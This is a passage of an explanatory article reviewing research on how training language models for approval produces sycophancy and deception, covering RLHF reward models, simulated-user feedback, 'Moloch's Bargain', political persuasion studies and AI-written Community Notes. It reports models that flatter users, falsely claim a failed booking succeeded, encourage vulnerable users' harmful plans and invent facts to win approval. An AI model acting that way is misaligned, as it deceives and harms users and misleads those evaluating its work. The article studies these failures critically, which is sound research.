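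Sharma and colleagues then tested that situation with 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a flattering reply, which persuasively endorsed the misconception, above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each flattering reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. Human raters also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

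Those raters were judging replies to someone else's mistake, but a ChatGPT user who gives a thumbs-up is judging a reply to their own, and so has more reason to enjoy being told they were right.

Later work has found a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement than this suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. They had a language model judge how agreeable each reply was in three datasets of human choices, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Each gap below, in percentage points, is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

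| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users comparing models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The most common result in every dataset was a tie, and much of the preference for agreement also appeared when the user was right. But Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own prompts, is the closest of the three datasets to a thumbs-up button, and its voters preferred the more agreeable reply by a large margin when the user's moral claim was wrong. In the same situation, the annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset built to study people's differing values, slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Who a developer asks and what it asks them seem to matter as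 much as any general human preference for flattery.

Sycophancy may not begin with human ratings, either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced it through the training of three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. On three tests, the models were already about as sycophantic before preference training as at the end. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the tendency came from the initial training text and from the stage in which a model imitates example replies.

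One of the largest increases came from a training stage that did not use human approval. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions on philosophy, politics and language research rose by 11.7 points during a final round of training that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Rewarding correct answers evidently does not necessarily make a model more independent on questions that the training does not check.

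Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their models may not represent larger ones. They also note that many of the example replies were written by other companies' models, which had themselves had preference training, so ratings could have had some influence that way. Either way, their result is compatible with OpenAI's account, because a model can pick up a tendency to agree early in training and a thumbs reward can still make that tendency worse, as OpenAI thinks happened in April.

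### Training on simulated users

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) described an experiment with user ratings as the only training signal in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, a small Meta model, Llama 3 8B, talked to users simulated by other language models, and the researchers then trained it on those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model was almost entirely well behaved at first, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

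In one setting, a simulated user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a poor rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The trained model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. At other times it talked the user out of the trip or kept asking for details as if the tool hadn't failed. Because the rating depended on what the user could see, a convincing lie was rated as highly as a real booking, at least until the user discovered it.

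In another setting, which imitated therapy, some users wanted encouragement for harmful plans, such as taking drugs again, and rewarded the chatbot when it encouraged them. The rest gave better ratings to sound advice. The researchers had included hints in the first group's backgrounds that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from the hints and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

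Such a pattern would not show up in average results. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than before training. Adding safety training did little to stop the behaviour. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation in place.

The experiment shows what such training can produce, but not how often real users would reward it. The researchers concede that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic, and they made the vulnerable users easier to identify than real people might be. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful replies and can be recognised from what they write.

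### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026) that people preferred flattering advice even though it made them less willing to mend a quarrel. Bad ratings are therefore unlikely to correct flattery.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the models in a preprint of the same title. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several open models, all tested between March and August 2025. The version of GPT-4o tested dated from November 2024, well before the withdrawn update. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be at fault in every case,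 but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is probably a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper gives the models' average as 48 above that baseline, or about 87%, more than double the human rate. On the Reddit posts, the human baseline was zero by design, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The figures for the three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47) average about 49.

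These rates also leave out many replies. For general advice, the researchers counted only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action, a median of 885 per model out of 3,027 questions. The 87% figure applies only to those replies.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effects. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got the supportive chatbot were more convinced afterwards that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point, or 10%. In the two experiments with imagined disputes, this willingness was 21% and 28% lower. In an exploratory analysis of messages that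 participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read supportive advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

Participants also rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they trusted the supportive chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In this setting, training a chatbot to earn thumbs-ups or return visits would have rewarded the advice that left people less willing to make amends.

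In the live chats, however, the researchers compared a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified with one instructed to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The critical chatbot may have caused part of the difference by making people more apologetic, and people may dislike being condemned more than they like being flattered. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and say that readers often took neutral replies as support. They measured Americans' intentions after a single session, and they deliberately chose ambiguous real conflicts, in which the user may sometimes have been right.

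### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to block releases over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results look good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing and might let volunteers try some updates early. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight in its use of feedback. That would help with advice people come to regret, but long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, and a user who never discovers an error will stay satisfied with the answer.

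In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating and more willing to push back on delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared it with GPT-4o found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. By October, customers could choose ChatGPT's personality, and Altman was promising that it could be friendlier again. Four employees with access to the company's Slack said that Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition that month and wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

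Personal information still increases sycophancy in newer tests. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported an experiment with 14 models and 3,298 messages written to invite agreement, such as a doubtful claim backed by flattery or an appeal to authority. They compared each model's replies with and without background about the user. A profile of the user placed directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, which gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from personal conversation in general, whether or not it contains information about the user.

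## Language models trained to win over an audience

A thumbs-up records one user's opinion of one reply, but sellers, candidates and influencers write for many people at once and succeed when more of them choose their message over a rival's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to succeed in this way, then tested whether their messages had become less honest. The share of dishonest messages rose on most of the tests, though sometimes by only a few in a thousand, and one model improved on one test for invented figures. The title refers to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about races to the bottom, in which each competitor gains by giving up something that all of them would rather keep.

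### Training on the winning message

The two models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, open models with about 8 billion parameters each. They wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, short campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models were instructed to stay true to the source. For social media, for example, they had to write a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

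OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters based on short biographies, many of them from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each item, the model in training wrote two messages. Every character read both, wrote down some thoughts and picked one of the messages. The characters saw only the messages, so they could not check claims against the source.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices.

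- In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the message that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and trained the model to reproduce both. They discarded the losing message.
- In text feedback, they did the same but also trained the model to predict what each character had written about the two messages.

The characters' choice is an extrinsic reward, even though another language model supplies it, and it measures approval. Training on this reward can lead a model to make unsupported claims. The original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the model mentioned "high-quality materials", and after training with text feedback, it described soft, flexible silicone, which appears nowhere in the product description. In another example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta,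 Pakistan, but the model trained with text feedback wrote that 80 people had died.

### Relative and absolute changes

El and Zou checked all the test items for such problems by having GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about each message. The table gives the share of messages flagged, averaged over three GPT-4o runs, with the relative change from the original model in brackets.

| Test | Model | Before | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
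|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
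| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

The judge flagged about 17 of Qwen's 1,024 posts as disinformation before training and about 49 after it, a rise of 188.6%. Llama's count fell from about 80 to 57. El and Zou report an average increase of 71.1% for this test, but they average relative changes, so Qwen's low starting point has a large effect on the result. The average rate of disinformation rose from 4.7% before training to 5.2% after it, a relative increase of about 11%.

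Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is even smaller in absolute terms, at about three extra pitches in 1,024. It also appears in only one of the judge's three runs. In the other two, GPT-4o flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training.

The disinformation test flagged only numbers and quantitative claims that the source didn't contain. It would flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere, but miss a lie that contained no number. The populism test flagged charged phrases such as "fight for the people", which needn't be false. El and Zou treat populism as harmful because it oversimplifies issues and sets groups against each other, but a rise in populist language is only weak evidence that a model's claims have become less true.

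### The figures in the abstract

For each task, the paper's abstract pairs a gain with one or more harms. Some of these pairs appear to combine results from different models or training methods.

| Task | Gain in the abstract | Source of the gain | Harm in the abstract | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, text feedback |
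| Elections | 4.9% | Llama, text feedback | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populism | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning |
| Social media | 7.5% | Qwen, text feedback | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more unsafe encouragement | Qwen, text feedback |

The version of Llama that gained 6.3 on sales had only 5.7% more misrepresentation. The mismatch can also understate the harm. The version that gained 4.9 in elections had 26.2% more disinformation, above the 22.3% in the abstract, although its populism rose by only 8.5%. El and Zou kept the same pairs in the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

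El and Zou set each trained model against its original version and let the simulated audience choose between their messages. The gain, which they call the excess win rate, is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate exceeds 50%. A gain of 6.3 on sales means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The gains are therefore not increases in sales or votes. Every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products, so total sales could not rise.

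The harms, by contrast, are relative changes. In percentage points, Qwen's win rate on social media rose by 7.5 and its disinformation by 3.1.

One side's gain is the other's loss, so the advantage from training should shrink if a rival trains its model too. When El and Zou set Llama's two trained versions against each other on sales, the result was 0.48 points from an even split. Both versions still had higher misrepresentation rates than the original model. This is the race to the bottom that the paper's title refers to, though the measured increase was small on sales.

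### Real readers, other audiences and a missing control

El and Zou also tested one of their models on people. They recruited 40 participants online, removed those who failed attention checks, and had the rest compare sales pitches written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers.

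This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more appealing to people as well as to GPT-4o-mini. It covers only one model, one method and one task, and the participants said what they would be more likely to buy but didn't spend any money. The statistical test treats the 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs of pitches. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, a sample of 49 pitches would be expected to include only one or two deceptive ones, so the check can't show whether people preferred deception.

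El and Zou checked the judge, GPT-4o, by labelling 20 messages by hand for each test. Its labels mostly matched theirs, least often on unsafe encouragement. But a sample this small can't rule out a false alarm rate of 1 or 2%, which would matter a lot on tests where the judge flags only about 2% of messages.

Some of the harms also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the country. The models again learned to win more often. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, but disinformation in elections did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 77.4% with text feedback and fell by 11.9% with rejection fine-tuning.

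El and Zou did not also train a model on messages picked at random, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from the audience's choices. Further training can make a model less truthful whatever the audience prefers. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with models fine-tuned on the same amount of Reddit text. Their truthfulness on a standard test fell by similar amounts, which suggests that training on social media text was responsible, whatever its source. The comparison with El and Zou's experiment is loose, because they trained their models on the models' own writing.

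No direct replication of *Moloch's Bargain* seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest later work is *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), which examined 2,583 emails between AI agents running competing businesses in a simulation. A classifier labelled 12.6% of the emails misaligned, mostly for false factual claims. The agents were more likely to send such emails when their stock was low or after receiving one. Nobody had trained these agents on an audience's choices or prompted them to deceive, so the result doesn't test El and Zou's explanation, but it suggests that competing models may make false claims without such training.

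### Persuasion and accuracy in political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence about people. It reports three experiments, later published in *Science*, with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for up to ten turns, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained a month later.

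The researchers then extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of each. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. Its ratings correlated well with those of two professional fact-checkers (0.84, where 1 is a perfect match), although the 198 messages compared all came from one older version of GPT-4o.

Accuracy varied with how the researchers made the models persuasive. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or presenting plenty of facts and evidence. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used this strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with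 78% under the other strategies.

The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The reward model is like the one in RLHF, except that it predicts persuasion instead of approval and selects among finished replies without changing the chatbot. As an alternative, they trained Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

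| Comparison | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with the reward model choosing replies, against Llama without it | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama trained to imitate persuasive conversations, against Llama without that training | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The third comparison involves OpenAI's training, which the researchers couldn't inspect, so they can't say what caused the change. The March 2025 model appears to be the one OpenAI restored when it withdrew the flattering April update.

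Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive given the model, strategy and training. These shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They contained 22.1 factual claims each, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations therefore had between six and seven wrong claims each, compared with about one in the average conversation.

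The participants were paid to take part in a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for this long, so the effects may be much smaller outside an experiment.

### Raters who approved wrong answers

Political claims can be hard to settle, but some tasks have known answers, so researchers can compare approval directly with correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this with two tasks. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

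For the story questions, the researchers trained Llama 2 with two reward models. One predicted the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, and the other predicted human judgements of answers and arguments about such stories. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because a pilot study had shown that people tend to check programs with a couple of simple tests.

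The researchers then had people evaluate answers from before and after the training without telling them which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each story question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. The people whose judgements had trained the second reward model had no time limit.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
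|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With two possible answers, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. The evaluators weren't careless. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

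The original model also invented evidence, but that evidence was often irrelevant, and the model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed.

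*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code behind the story experiment. The code cut each story short before giving it to the language model, and for 86 to 88% of the questions the remaining text did not contain enough information to find the answer. The reward models never received the stories. The language model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognise one, but a persuasive argument could still earn a high score.

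They reran the general-preferences version with full stories for both models, a newer Llama model that could read longer texts, and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They then shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, and accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, as it had when they reproduced the original setup, so the older model may also have contributed to the original result. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They did no such rerun for programming, although the software had also shortened about a third of those problems.

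Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said they had withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text, and that many companies also cut long inputs. Chandna and colleagues objected that the original paper mentioned neither choice. They accept that training on human feedback can reward deception, and Carroll had co-authored the earlier experiment in which a chatbot learned to lie about failed bookings. But they dispute that Wen and colleagues showed this happening in an ordinary training setup.

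The dispute does not overturn the narrower result that training for approval can make wrong answers more convincing when neither the model nor the rater has access to what makes an answer right. Wen and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for actual correctness. It answered correctly more often and misled evaluators far less when it was wrong.

### Whether falsehood itself earns the reward

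An audience could reward falsehood in two ways. It might prefer the false content itself, as when a user enjoys hearing that a mistaken belief is right. Or it might reward qualities such as detail or confidence, which models can supply more easily if they don't keep to the facts. The remedy depends partly on which is happening.

El and Zou's results mostly point to the second. Their simulated customers could see that one pitch was more specific than the other, but had no way to know that the silicone was invented. Deception as they measured it was also too rare to explain most of the gains. After training with text feedback, the judge flagged 4.79% of Qwen's social media posts for disinformation. Even if those posts had won every vote, they would account for only about 2.4 of the 7.5 points Qwen gained. Llama's posts won more often after training but contained fewer invented numbers.

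Hackenburg and colleagues tested the question more directly by telling one model to use fabricated information. Compared with when it was told only to use facts and evidence, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, and it was no more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because such a small increase might not have had a measurable effect. In a second analysis of all the experimental conditions, those with more claims tended to be more persuasive, but for a given number of claims, having more inaccurate ones did not help.

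The same data suggest how false claims get in. Under the facts-and-evidence strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. If 62% of 25 claims were accurate under that strategy and about 78% of 10 under the others, that is between 15 and 16 accurate claims compared with roughly 8, so only about half of the 15 extra claims were accurate. The model may use its safest facts first and become less reliable as it adds more, while listeners who can't tell the difference still find the extra claims persuasive.

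If so, training could penalise false claims and keep most of the persuasive effect. The Llama models that imitated persuasive conversations became more accurate and no less persuasive. Another option is to give raters the information they need to check an answer, as Chandna and colleagues did when they restored the stories. El and Zou suggest testing for harmful behaviour during training, but warn that no set of tests will catch everything. For example, a model penalised for stating numbers that are not in the source could still promise "high-quality materials". Instructions alone are not enough, since El and Zou's models had been told from the start to stay faithful to the source.

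A seller who sticks to the truth could still lose customers, even if buyers have no preference for falsehood. Once a pitch has used every true detail in the product description, a competitor can add an invented one and look better informed. This is a reason to apply any rule against invented details to every seller. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act already prohibits deceptive sales practices, whether a person or a model writes the pitch. Developers can also restrict what customers train their models to do, but they do so unevenly. When El and Zou tried to repeat their experiment on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

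## Community Notes and rewards for agreement across political divides

Community Notes is the crowdsourced fact-checking programme on X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This is a harder test than a sales pitch or a campaign speech faces, since those succeed if more people prefer them to their rivals. The ratings are still an extrinsic signal that comes from human opinion, like a thumbs-up.

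Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced their own versions. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues described the algorithm in *Birdwatch* (2022) and wanted it to select notes that were both "objectively informative and subjectively helpful". The algorithm directly measures only whether raters find a note helpful. This limitation matters more now that language models write many of the notes, because a model can learn what raters like.

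### How the score works

Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, set out the core of the scoring model, which predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = global mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The global mean is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and the rater term is how generous a particular rater is. The two viewpoint numbers, one for the rater and one for the note, are on a common scale. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The note term is how much better the note is rated than its raters' habits and viewpoints would predict. X shows a note if this term is high enough.

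The model fits all the numbers together from the ratings alone, without any labels for who is on the left or the right. The viewpoint scale therefore comes from who tends to agree with whom. In practice, it closely matches political ideology, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

In an example with invented numbers, two notes each receive ratings from ten people, eight of whom find it helpful. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1 and right-leaning raters −1. The global mean is 0.5, every rater term is 0, and a note needs a term of at least 0.2 to appear.

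| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 0 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Average rating | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0 | 0.3 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

For Note A, a viewpoint of 0.5 explains every rating. The model predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the left and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for raters on the right, so the note term is 0. Note A's average was high only because most of its raters leaned left. Raters on both sides gave Note B the same average, so viewpoint explains none of its ratings, and its note term is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

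The example leaves out the model's penalty on large values. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) shows that, with the other numbers held fixed, the note term equals the sum of the leftover ratings divided by the number of ratings plus a constant. Note B's 10 leftover ratings add up to 3, so if the constant is 2, its term falls to 3 ÷ (10 + 2) = 0.25. A hundred ratings in the same proportions would give 30 ÷ (100 + 2), or about 0.29. A note with few ratings therefore needs a higher average leftover rating to pass.

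The note term in effect predicts how helpful someone halfway between the two camps would find the note, so a note doesn't have to please both equally. If everyone on the left and 60% of those on the right found a note helpful, the midpoint would again be 0.8 and the note would score as well as Note B. X adds further checks to this core formula.

### Accuracy, spread and delay

The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but narrow. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Authoritative sources on vaccines are plentiful, so notes about breaking news or elections may be less accurate. The study also came out before X allowed AI writers.

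Posts spread more slowly after a note is attached. Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that received notes with a weighted mix of other posts that had spread in a similar way, and found a 46% drop in reposts after a note was attached. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced spread by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

These reductions affect only reposts made after the note appears. If a post gets 80% of its reposts before then, cutting the rest by 46% reduces the total by only about 9%. A *Nature Communications* study from May 2026 covered 237,180 noted posts, along with their reposts. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) reports that the study concluded notes often come too late for the early stage, when posts spread fastest.

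Some of the delay is deliberate. According to its documentation in March 2025, X delayed every note by at least 30 minutes, and by up to 180 if a separate model predicted the note would lose its helpful status. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, also found that notes were slow to appear, and linked such criticism to a new scoring method that X began piloting in November 2025.

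Most notes are never shown. Among notes by human writers that had at least ten ratings or had already reached a verdict, Miller and colleagues report that 10.4% were rated helpful, 9.0% were rated not helpful, and the rest, about four in five, stayed undecided. Many other notes are not shown because they have too few ratings. A note needs about ten, and 54% of all undecided notes have fewer.

### Language models as note writers

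Li, De and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed in June 2025 that language models should write notes alongside people, but that only people should rate them. They also proposed training the models on those ratings, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a draft, and the system would combine those predictions into an expected note term to use as the reward. Unlike in ordinary RLHF, a draft that pleased one group of raters and annoyed another would receive little reward.

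X admitted its first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Anyone can run one, but it must first submit 50 trial notes, which X checks automatically for working links, abuse and opinionated wording. X's own Community Writer is by far the largest. Miller and colleagues built it at SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. It uses both the standard Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, a version with extra training on data about notes that people had found helpful. The team doesn't describe the training method, so it isn't clear whether CN Grok was trained with the reinforcement learning that Li and colleagues had proposed.

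Predicted ratings also guide the system after training. Each model writes up to three drafts, and a smaller model picks the one it predicts raters will like best. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to pass. One of them compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the linked sources, so it does test the draft against outside evidence. Once a note has a few ratings, another model deletes the note if it seems to be failing.

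By the programme's own measures, this works very well. In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using only 22% of raters' ratings. Miller and colleagues say that AI writers have helped raise the number of notes shown each day by 86% since launch.

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, but their figures suggest that human output may have fallen slightly. If the writer's 52% share in June still held in September, when they measured the growth, everyone else's notes came to 48% of 1.86, or about 0.89 of the level before AI writers. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different months. Li and colleagues had warned that people might lose the motivation to write. Among posts with a shown note, 42% had no human proposal, which Miller and colleagues take as a sign that people were satisfied with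 the AI note. But some people may have stopped looking for posts to correct, and others may never have seen the post.

X has since added Collaborative Notes, in which people help to revise an AI draft. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how an experienced contributor flags a post, a model drafts a note, raters score and comment on it, and the model then revises it. The system readily replaces a note rated not helpful, but changes to one rated helpful must meet a very high bar unless the note proves inaccurate. The process lets raters correct errors, but it also gives the model several attempts to find wording they will accept.

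### What raters liked about AI notes

Li and Bakker ran an independent AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched for evidence with one of xAI's Grok models, then used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. They did not train the models on ratings, but they refined their prompts by reading the notes. They also asked the models for sources from across the political spectrum.

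X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. But AI writers could start only after enough users had flagged a post, so their notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher on average, 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in how many would have been shown was not statistically significant.

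On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, but for right-leaning raters the estimated difference was only about 0.01. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time.

Raters could also attach tags to explain their ratings. The first two rows below give the share of favourable ratings with each tag, and the last three give the share of unfavourable ratings. Ratings of "somewhat helpful" count in both groups.

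| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

Raters liked the AI notes' sources and tone, but the small difference in how often they tagged AI and human notes as incorrect was not significant. The AI notes' sources also scored higher on an outside rating of factual reporting, averaging 3.48 out of 5 against 3.21 for the human notes' sources, among the websites Li and Bakker could match to it. But a note can misrepresent a reliable source. The AI writer also tended to take jokes and opinions literally, which helps explain why raters so often thought its notes unnecessary.

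### Where agreement and truth come apart

Agreement across a political divide is good evidence that a note is free of errors people make because they suit their side, but not of mistakes both sides share. Suppose a post correctly says that people use far more than 10% of their brains, and a note wrongly says they use only 10%. If four in five people on each side believe this myth and rate the note accordingly, it gets the same score as Note B.

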